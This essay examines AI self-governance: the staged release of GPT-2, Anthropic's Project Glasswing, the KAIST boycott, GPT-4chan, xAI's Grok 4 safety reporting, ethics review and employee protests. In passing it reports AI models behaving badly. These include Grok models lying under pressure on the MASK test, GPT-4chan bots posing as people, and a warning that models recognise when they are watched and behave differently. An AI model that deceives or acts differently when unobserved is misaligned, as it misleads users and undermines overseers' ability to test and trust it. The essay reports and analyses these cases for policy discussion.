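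In May OpenAI described its plan as a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch for misuse at each stage. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers to reconstruct what happened. A senior member of OpenAI recalled using GPT-2 on his laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and being startled at how good it was. The decision was also partly symbolic, because OpenAI's staff expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted the field to get used to caution before it mattered. They hurried because Google researchers had just described similar work and listed long, realistic articles among its exciting uses.

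The decision to withhold GPT-2 annoyed many researchers. The model used familiar methods on a larger scale, and one critic mocked the idea that a slightly better score on a standard test had suddenly made a model dangerous. Others complained that journalists had tried it before scientists could. Shevlane attributes part of this hostility to how science awards credit. A laboratory that calls its model too dangerous to publish also implies that it has made a breakthrough, so its warning sounds like advertising.

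Several groups then built their own versions. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published the training code but at first held back the largest models, which researchers could request by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google.

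In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used computing worth around $43,000, which Google gave him free. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained how propagandists might use the model. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made a different argument. He thought that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that AI developers would one day need a custom of letting one another take their time. Leahy did not want to be the famous case of someone who broke that custom, and he kept the model private. (It turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

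Nobody had a similar conversation with Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no answer. In August they published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of the model that anyone could download. By then OpenAI had released its second-largest version but not the largest. In September researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of its text, including the style of an online conspiracy-theory forum. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, and one of its staff acknowledged that the copies had contributed to the decision.

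### Who held back

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It delayed malicious people's access to a downloadable model comparable to the full GPT-2 by about four to seven months.

Companies cooperated more than their critics had predicted. Hugging Face trained its own version and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger, but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. In doing so, it nearly followed the rule of complying in action while defying in thought. NVIDIA published the code for a model more than five times as large but withheld the weights. Shevlane's OpenAI source said NVIDIA did this because it feared bad publicity.

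A company can tell its researchers not to publish, and it employs lawyers and policy staff who consider the risks. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish, and nobody oversees an undergraduate working at home. So the companies' restraint did not protect against people who worked elsewhere. Corporate control over publication also has dangers. In 2020 Google's internal reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google cited academic standards, but many outsiders suspected suppression, and Gebru left the company.

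Google also undercut the staged release by letting the Grover team, Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce train their models on its cloud. Gokaslan said Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its own chips rather than NVIDIA's. Google's team was happy to help the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly. As their supplier of computing power, Google could have prevented several of the copies, but it had a commercial reason to encourage them.

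OpenAI made things worse by giving outside researchers so little access. It chose four research groups as partners, and Zellers found the terms he was offered too restrictive for his work. His team and the Brown students both built their own models partly because they could not study OpenAI's. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let people use the model remotely, so outsiders could study it but not copy it. OpenAI could also monitor use and ban customers who broke its rules. This arrangement lasted longer than the withholding of GPT-2, mainly because GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing to train and few outsiders could afford to reproduce it.

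### When publication helps the attacker

Most people who published copies of GPT-2 argued that openness would help defenders. They borrowed the argument from computer security, where researchers commonly publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether the argument also applies to AI.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Who they are depends on what a laboratory publishes. A scientific idea helps experts, finished code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help anyone who could not afford the training. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the problem, whether a remedy exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it.

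| Published knowledge | Is there a good remedy? | How does the remedy spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | Usually a patch within weeks | Often by automatic update |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the whole lock system | Building by building |
| A method for imitating a voice | Detection, which may mean monitoring calls | Companies and the public must change their habits |
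| Uranium enrichment in the 1960s | None against the resulting bomb | Not applicable |

Publishing software flaws is unusually helpful to defenders because the flaws can be patched. AI that imitates people exploits ordinary habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice, which no software update can change. Automatic detectors help less than their makers hope, since an attacker can use a published detector to select the fakes it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

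They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. A researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to adopt, because the excuse becomes true if everyone relies on it. This is the right question for a community choosing its norms. It is less helpful to a single laboratory that knows a rival will publish next week, because withholding then delays publication by a week and perhaps sets a precedent.

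Their analysis covers only how publication affects misuse. It leaves out faster science, economic growth and the public's ability to see what laboratories are doing, any of which might justify publishing something that somewhat helps attackers.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model for a reason much closer to traditional computer security. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good at finding serious flaws in software. As Willison (2026) reported on the day of the announcement, Anthropic said that it had already found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. Anthropic named this arrangement Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft,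 JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. (Cooperation between such large rivals raises antitrust doubts as well.)

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that these included power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

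This is a promising case for delay under the conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe set out. Defenders can repair software, updates reach users quickly, and the partners maintain some of the most widely used code. The programme follows the old custom of telling the maker about a flaw before telling the public, but its tool finds thousands of flaws. It also avoids one mistake of the GPT-2 release by giving the model to the organisations best placed to use it for defence.

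The weak point in the evidence is that Anthropic counted flaws found rather than flaws repaired, and attackers can still exploit unrepaired flaws. Organisations outside the programme must also rely on those inside it to make repairs.

Anthropic has restricted later versions too. According to notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of American organisations once the US government approved. So the government also had control over access, and its decisions could interrupt the defenders' work as well. Access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

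### What a few months buy

In the statement Willison quoted, Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. The open-weight lag measures how soon this happens, as the time from a capability's first appearance in a private model to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. Once that model is out, a criminal can run it on his own computer, where no provider can refuse his requests or close his account. The lag therefore limits how long one developer's restraint can protect anyone.

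Shevlane measured a lag of four to seven months for the full GPT-2. The same lag for Mythos Preview would have ended between August and November 2026. GPT-2 is a poor guide to newer models, though, because students could copy it with donated computing, while the cost of training protected GPT-3 for longer. The lag in a dangerous skill can also differ from the lag in general test scores, since an open-weight model that writes worse essays than a private one might be just as good at breaking into a server.

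The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they know of 10,000 serious flaws and repair 20 per cent of the remaining ones each month. After four months about 4,100 would remain, and after seven about 2,100. If they repair only 5 per cent a month, about 8,100 would remain after four months and 7,000 after seven. In this example, quadrupling the repair rate leaves far fewer flaws than adding three months to the delay. A developer that withholds a model should therefore put as much effort into getting flaws repaired as into guarding the weights.

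If no remedy exists, a delay only postpones the harm. That is still worthwhile if the harm is grave, and somebody may find a remedy in the meantime. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that the feared flood of machine-written disinformation on public platforms had not yet appeared. Supporters of the delay could credit it for this, critics could say there had never been much danger, and the episode doesn't show who was right. The clearest benefit of the delay was practice at holding back a model, but it also made OpenAI somewhat less credible the next time it gave a warning.

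### The case for openness

Advocates of openness can accept all of this and still object to leaving the decision with the company that owns the model, because restriction usually suits its business. Critics suspected OpenAI of restricting its work for commercial reasons in 2019, when it was moving away from nonprofit status and seeking investment. Remote access to GPT-3, which made misuse easier to control, was also OpenAI's first commercial product. When a company holds the only evidence, the public cannot easily tell whether it is being cautious or promoting its product. Open publication lets outsiders check the company's claims.

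Releasing a model also lets far more people work on its faults. No laboratory has enough staff to explore everything a large model can do, and several of the researchers Shevlane interviewed said that a model's dangers become clear only when many people test it in different ways. The most important harms may be in fields where the laboratory has no expertise. A developer that chooses who tests its model may also leave out people who would have found a fault.

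Another argument against withholding models is that it concentrates power. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and a government can take control of all those models by pressuring those companies. People who have a model's weights do not depend on a company's goodwill or an export licence to use it. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest.

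Defenders need that independence too. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model to analyse the July 2026 break-in. Hospitals and small software projects that no company thinks to invite into a programme like Glasswing need the same independence.

These are strong arguments, but they do not all support publishing weights. Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a fake-news generator together with its detector should make the world safer, when releasing 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would not. Zellers answered that he would not give everyone a machine gun, but would let researchers study them. On that view, scrutiny requires giving many researchers access, which remote use and supervised copies can largely provide. One doctoral student who favoured openness recognised that by the time outsiders discover that a publicly released model is dangerous, everyone already has it.

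Remote access does not resolve the concern about power, because whoever grants access can withdraw it. Supporters of withholding worry that a harmful model may be impossible to recall once released, while supporters of openness worry that control over AI could become permanently concentrated. For most models the danger from release is small, so openness is the better default. There is a good case for withholding a model when it could do severe harm, few others can copy it, and defenders are using the delay to prepare. The case would be stronger if someone other than the developer decided when to end the delay. Anthropic has said that it will not make Mythos-level capabilities widely available until it has "highly robust safeguards", but that commitment sets no date and leaves Anthropic to judge when the safeguards are robust enough.

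## Professional disapproval, boycotts and codes of conduct

A professional norm is a rule that people in an occupation expect one another to follow, and they think less of anyone who breaks it. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private partly to avoid a reputation for breaking such a norm, though no law or contract required him to keep it private.

A norm restrains a developer only if most colleagues believe the conduct is wrong and the developer knows that they do. Colleagues must also be able to see a breach, such as a missing safety report. And the developer must stand to lose something, such as reputation, a job offer, promising recruits or a place at a conference. In the two-lab race described earlier, a penalty had to average more than $2 billion to deter a lab that believed in the danger. Harsh criticism from other researchers won't cost a company that much, but it might if enough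 good engineers refused to work there.

In 2016 Seth Baum distinguished extrinsic measures, which outsiders impose on AI developers, from intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build safe systems. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his paper, counts constraints and incentives as extrinsic. A constraint requires or forbids a design, while an incentive makes it more or less attractive. Intrinsic measures include cultivating norms, choosing messengers whom developers respect and attaching a stigma to harmful AI.

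Baum warned that the success of extrinsic measures can depend on how developers react to them. A rule they accept needs little enforcement, but one they resent can provoke a backlash. He noted that American environmentalists had promoted pollution taxes because they expected industry to accept them more readily than outright limits, but industry had largely managed to avoid the taxes too.

Baum classed public disapproval as an incentive, because it is a social penalty, but noted that it can also cultivate a norm. For example, an angry open letter may make the person it names more resistant but still persuade a graduate student who has not yet released anything.

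### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's top universities, launched a defence and AI project with Hanwha Systems, a maker of cluster munitions. Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott by more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries. According to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, they refused to visit KAIST, host its visitors or cooperate with its research programmes. In a letter quoted by Crowder (2018), the researchers said they would boycott KAIST until its president gave an assurance that the new centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. They said they had already sought this assurance without success.

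KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, responded within hours that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published his statement. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that by 9 April the 56 signatories had agreed to keep up their academic contacts with KAIST.

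The boycott had several advantages that are rare in AI. A research university needs foreign colleagues, and the signatories could withhold their cooperation without permission. They also asked for something that KAIST could do immediately and without giving up much.

The signatories won a public promise. There is much less evidence that KAIST's research changed, since Shin denied that the university had ever meant to build such weapons. The letter did not require KAIST to close the centre or allow an inspection. Walsh considered the reply a success, according to IFLScience, but he doubted that scientists could keep meaningful control over an autonomous submarine. If he was right, KAIST could have kept its promise as it understood it and still built something the signatories opposed. The boycott also put no direct pressure on Hanwha, which could look for other engineers.

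### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher known for his YouTube videos explaining new papers, had less to lose than a university. In June 2022 he published a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than three million threads from a message board full of racist and extremist posts. Bots running the model had already posted over 30,000 messages on the board while posing as people. Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

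Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to the model on the day of the video. Hugging Face first limited access with a hastily built gate and then disabled the model (The Gradient, 2022). By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bots' posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" (Fortune, 2022). But one of his staff acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted the company before releasing the model, when the gate was not ready.

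On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. By 5 July it had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and senior researchers at Meta and DeepMind. The statement mainly condemned the bots' deceptive posting, and accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech.

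Complaints on Twitter and on Hugging Face's own forum probably led the company to disable the model. The statement came afterwards, so it played no part in that decision. The complaints worked because the company controlled the download page and was listening, although it could do nothing about existing copies. The more lasting result was the gate, which let the platform limit access to a model without removing it.

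Kilcher defended the project as a prank. He asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm and argued that other available models could do as much. The Gradient replied that this was like publishing a malware kit and then, days later, citing the lack of victims as proof that it was harmless. That reply is sound with regard to the release, which has to be judged on foreseeable risk. But Kilcher was right that nobody had measured how much his model added to what a spammer could already do.

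Disapproval can also attract the attention that a provocateur wants. The video became the fifth most viewed on Kilcher's channel, and messages on his public chat server showed that he and his followers had to some extent expected AI ethicists to object. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. Researchers who see this abuse may keep quiet in future.

Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of the model but disliked the statement. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes his view that condemning "a single independent researcher" in this way looked like mob behaviour. He had a point about proportion, since hundreds of signatures put far more pressure on one person than on a large company. The signatories also conceded that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly.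 They were therefore censuring Kilcher under a standard the field had not written down, though researchers hardly needed a written rule to know that deceiving thousands of people was wrong.

### Grok 4

On 9 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (also called a system card or model card). An earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in public posts that week. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*).

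*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied to critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

xAI did publish safety documents afterwards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. The same day xAI (2025) issued a Risk Management Framework, its version of a safety framework, which states the dangers that trigger particular safeguards. Whether the critics brought this about depends on what else was happening:

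| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | xAI publishes a draft framework and promises an update within three months |
| 10 May | xAI misses that deadline |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 without a model card |
| Mid-July | Barak and Marks criticise the release |
| 31 July | xAI says it will sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI |
| 2 August | EU duties for general-purpose AI begin to apply |
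| 20 August | xAI publishes the framework and the model card |

The timing gives the critics some support, since xAI published its first model card five weeks after they asked for one. But the framework was already overdue, and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained about it in May.

European law is a strong rival explanation for the model card. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that signed the voluntary code would gain legal certainty, and the European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. The card mentions customers in the EU but not the critics. The timing of enforcement counts slightly against this explanation, because xAI was in no immediate danger of a fine over Grok 4. The Maltese regulator IDPC's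 *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that enforcement would begin a year later for new models and two years later for those already on the market. The criticism may have hastened the card or added to its contents, but nothing on record shows that it did.

The card's contents show why the critics were right to want one. xAI had found that Grok 4 scored 60 per cent on a test of practical virology, on which human experts score 22 per cent. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, adds that the model had no meaningful safeguards at its release in July. Grok 4 would still describe how to make the nerve gas sarin in the week after xAI announced its new protections, though it stopped soon afterwards.

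xAI then began publishing regularly, releasing the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April. xAI (2025) also revised its framework on 31 December, the day before a Californian law requiring such documents took effect.

The company's conduct improved less than its paperwork. The August framework allowed xAI to deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 had lied in 43 per cent. About a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9 per cent. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports xAI's excuse that the limit did not matter for a model meant for programming. The framework had made no such exception. (AI Lab Watch thinks the test says almost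 nothing about catastrophic risk anyway.)

By early 2026 xAI faced worldwide anger because Grok had produced nonconsensual pornographic images of women and children for weeks before staff intervened, according to CNN (2026). That July the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade for safety and lowered its ranking from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI evidently adopted the norm of publishing a safety report, whether because of its critics or the law, but a company can publish a report without becoming more careful.

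### Critics who work for rivals

Barak wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, and insisted that "it's not about competition". But OpenAI stood to gain if customers came to distrust Grok, and its own record was poor. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Marks admitted that both companies had failings, but argued that they at least ran safety tests and documented the findings.

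A critic's motive is a good reason to check his claims, and anyone could check this one by looking for the missing card. Willison, an independent developer, looked and did not find one. Microsoft warned customers in its catalogue entry for Grok 4 that its tests had found the model "less aligned" than others it sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful output. Microsoft is not neutral, because it is a major investor in OpenAI, but it was also selling Grok 4 and had little to gain by putting off its own customers.

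Self-interest is a more serious objection to the word "reckless" than to the complaint about the card. To call xAI reckless, Marks had to judge how dangerous Grok 4 was and how little testing xAI had done, and he could see neither directly. Rivalry also affects which faults people hear about. Employees notice a competitor's missing report sooner than their own employer's weak test, and they risk less by mentioning it.

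A rival's criticism deserves more trust when it appeals to a rule that also burdens the critic's own company. Barak and Marks met this standard fairly well, since their employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to publish system cards under the same rule. Independent watchdogs can apply such a rule more evenly, but they have less access to the models and fewer staff who understand them.

### Ethics review and codes of conduct

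Public criticism usually starts after a release, when it is too late to prevent it. Conferences can ask questions earlier because researchers want them to accept their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every author to write a statement on the possible effects of the work on society. Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, describe the main arrangements that followed:

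| Arrangement | What the researcher must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Write a statement of good and bad effects | Reviewers, who could flag ethical problems |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Fill in a checklist | Reviewers, who could refer papers to an ethics committee |
| ICLR, another machine-learning conference | Acknowledge a code of ethics | Reviewers, who could flag possible breaches |
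| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Name the risks and explain how to reduce them when applying for funding | The university |

The worst a conference can do to an author is reject the paper. Rejection matters to a doctoral student who needs publications, but Kilcher released his model through YouTube and Hugging Face, and xAI sold Grok 4 as a product. A conference could not have stopped either release.

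Most researchers in one survey had spent less than two hours on their NeurIPS 2020 statements. Another study, of draft papers, found that authors tended to discuss their contribution to research and neglect people whom the work might harm. Two larger analyses found that the quality of engagement varied widely and that authors preferred to write about benefits. None of these findings shows whether the requirement led anybody to drop or alter a dangerous project, which is the result that matters for self-policing. They also come from the first year, when authors had no practice.

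Srikumar and colleagues point out that authors may write their statement when the research is nearly finished. Stanford's review comes before the work begins, when the plan is still easy to change. But most conferences had no ethics review in 2022, including the leading computer-vision conferences, even though their field is closer to practical use than much of the theory presented at NeurIPS. Company laboratories, which produce many of the most cited papers, also disclose little about their internal reviews. Some researchers object that such reviews could restrict open inquiry, or that they lack the expertise to predict how others will use their work. The second objection is a reason to give them expert help, since an author who cannot foresee any consequences has little basis for assuring others that there are none.

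Codes of conduct cover a professional's work beyond any single paper. The best known in computing is the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists. The ACM can expel members who break it, but people don't have to be members to build or sell AI. Srikumar and colleagues conclude that ethical codes in science have not been enough without norms that the whole community shares and discusses. A code can still help employees under pressure from a manager, because they can point to a published rule rather than a personal objection.

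### Licensing engineers

If AI developers needed a licence, as doctors do, the profession could impose a much heavier penalty by revoking it. But it is hard to decide who should need one. A law that required a licence to modify any model would cover millions of students and hobbyists, and officials could not find most of those who ignored it. A narrower law could require a licensed engineer to approve each release of a frontier model, much as a structural engineer signs the drawings for a bridge. This would be easier to enforce because those engineers would work for a small number of known companies.

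Under the narrow version, an engineer could refuse to approve a release that had not passed its tests, and the company could not simply hand the decision to an unlicensed manager. The rule might have delayed Grok 4, but it would not have affected GPT-4chan, which one man built by modifying an existing model. It also would not affect a criminal using a downloaded model.

The main objection to an examining board is that it needs an accepted body of knowledge to test engineers on. Structural engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold. But Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI act as its developers intend, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for doing this with AI far more capable than people (Fortune, 2026). A board could still examine engineers on narrower duties, such as running the required tests, securing the test environment and reporting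 accidents. It would need safeguards to stop large companies from using the examination to shut out newcomers. Like a medical board, it would also need a statute to give it authority.

### Disagreement about the danger

Norms and licences depend on some agreement about what careful work is. In September 2026, leading figures in the industry openly disagreed about whether the gravest danger, human extinction, was real. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Musk, called for slower development of frontier models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that the fears were "made up", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Chinese officials called the warnings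 "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* described the proposed slowdown as a way to "contain" Chinese developers.

Both sides had money at stake. A slowdown would reduce demand for the chips Nvidia sells. The Western companies calling for restraint were losing business to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and only three Western models ranked among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Tom's Hardware suggests that safety rules could help the Western companies shut out these rivals, but admits that this is speculation. These interests don't show whether the danger is real. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement that no experiment has confirmed, and Huang's dismissal has no better support.

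The split weakens disapproval because a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary will not be ashamed of ignoring it, and may win praise from colleagues who agree. In the two-lab example, deterring a lab that did not believe in the disaster took twice the penalty. Chinese companies also have less reason to care what American researchers think of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI failing grades, but cautioned that self-governance is far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, partly because China already regulates advanced AI.

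People who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction can still agree on narrower rules. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control, and a developer can accept a duty to report a break-in by its agents without expecting extinction. Barak cited DeepSeek as a company that published safety information when xAI did not. These rules concern harms that people have already seen or documents that anyone can look for. A norm of halting a model's training because of what its successors might do would need much more agreement, and in September 2026 the company that supplies most of the industry's chips did not support it.

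## Employees who object, resign or report

A company that ignores its critics still needs employees to build its models. Those employees also know about unreleased models and failed tests that outsiders never hear of. They can restrain the company by withholding their work or by passing on what they know. These methods differ in how much the employee may lose and in what they can force the company to do.

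| Method | Cost to the employee | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting inside the company | A manager's goodwill, perhaps a promotion | A reply, and a change only if somebody in charge agrees |
| Protesting with colleagues | Little for each person in a large group, more for the organisers | A choice between giving way and risking the loss of many staff |
| Resigning | Salary, future shares and access to information | The expense of a replacement, and publicity if the reason is public |
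| Whistleblowing | Possibly the job, and a lawsuit over confidentiality | An investigation, if whoever receives the report has the power to open one |

Even objecting privately can go badly for an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, and most of her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to raise future concerns, probably can't either.

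### Scarce workers with a shared culture

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He attributed the campaigns' successes to the workers' shared culture and to the difficulty of replacing these workers.

A shared culture helps because managers and governments listen more readily to experts who agree. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want the same policies. The scientists and strategists who influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are a well-known example. AI researchers went to the same few conferences and published on the same websites, and Belfield judged them more united than the people who wanted to play down AI's dangers. He was less sure that they would stay united in the argument over military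 work.

AI specialists had bargaining power because they were scarce. They could harm an employer's interests by refusing to agree, and could withstand the consequences themselves. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggests that employers could not find enough of them. They could also afford to quit, and a manager has more reason to listen to an employee who might really leave. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

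Few of these workers belonged to a union, however, and many had signed confidentiality agreements that restricted what they could say even after leaving. Belfield also expected universities to train many more specialists. Unless demand grew as fast, each specialist would become easier to replace. A larger workforce whose members had not started their careers at the same small conferences might also be less united.

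### Project Maven

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

The episode fits Belfield's explanation well. Google could not easily have replaced thousands of skilled staff. It also depends on the public using its services, so it had more to fear from bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, which relies more on large clients.

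But the employees had two advantages that had little to do with culture or scarcity. First, Google could meet their demand without much harm, since it gave up one contract and kept the rest of its business. Second, they were defending the status quo. Belfield uses the idea of a veto player, someone who must consent before a change can happen. The Pentagon and some managers wanted technology companies to do more military work and needed engineers to do it, so the engineers could block the change by refusing, without having to persuade anybody.

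Their success was narrow. In August 2018 they learned that Google had been secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two anonymous employees complained that organising against one project after another amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". The principles also depended on the company's continued support, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI weapons.

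### The protests of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told NPR that AI systems were improving very quickly and that nobody yet knew how to control them safely. Other researchers and lawmakers from both parties responded to his posts. He was hopeful about a remedy because he thought "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

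Some of his peers spoke out without leaving. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* names Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, whose estimate of the risk of extinction had drawn attention, and Daniel Selsam at OpenAI. Selsam warned that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. The heads of both companies called for slower development that month, but the Hugging Face break-in may also have influenced them, so it is impossible to say how much influence their employees had.

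*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Mills had more than two dozen sources, a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous, and their accounts don't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

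OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company promised in its reply to stop training. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to the report by calling for oversight of AI laboratories and said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

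Employees who want a halt in training are in a much weaker position than Google's staff were in 2018. Training stronger models is now the ordinary business of AI companies, so employees can't get a halt unless managers agree to it. A halt would also cost a company far more than losing one Pentagon contract. Staff disagree about whether a halt is necessary, which weakens the unity that Belfield thought so important.

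A demand to keep dangerous models from the public is easier to grant, because a company can still profit from a model it uses only for its own research. But granting it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If companies keep their best models to themselves, customers and independent researchers will see less of them, and employees will be almost the only people able to notice reckless use.

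### When models do more of the research

Employees would lose bargaining power if their companies needed fewer of them. According to NPR, people at the major laboratories repeatedly describe running many models highly autonomously for very long periods. How much this weakens employees' bargaining power depends on whether the models replace researchers or make each one more productive.

Suppose 100 of a laboratory's 500 equally productive researchers threaten to resign over a new model. If people do all the research, losing those 100 would cut the laboratory's output by 20 per cent. If models do half the research on their own, it would cut output by only 10 per cent. But if each researcher directs an equal share of the models' work, and nobody else can take over that share, output would still fall by 20 per cent.

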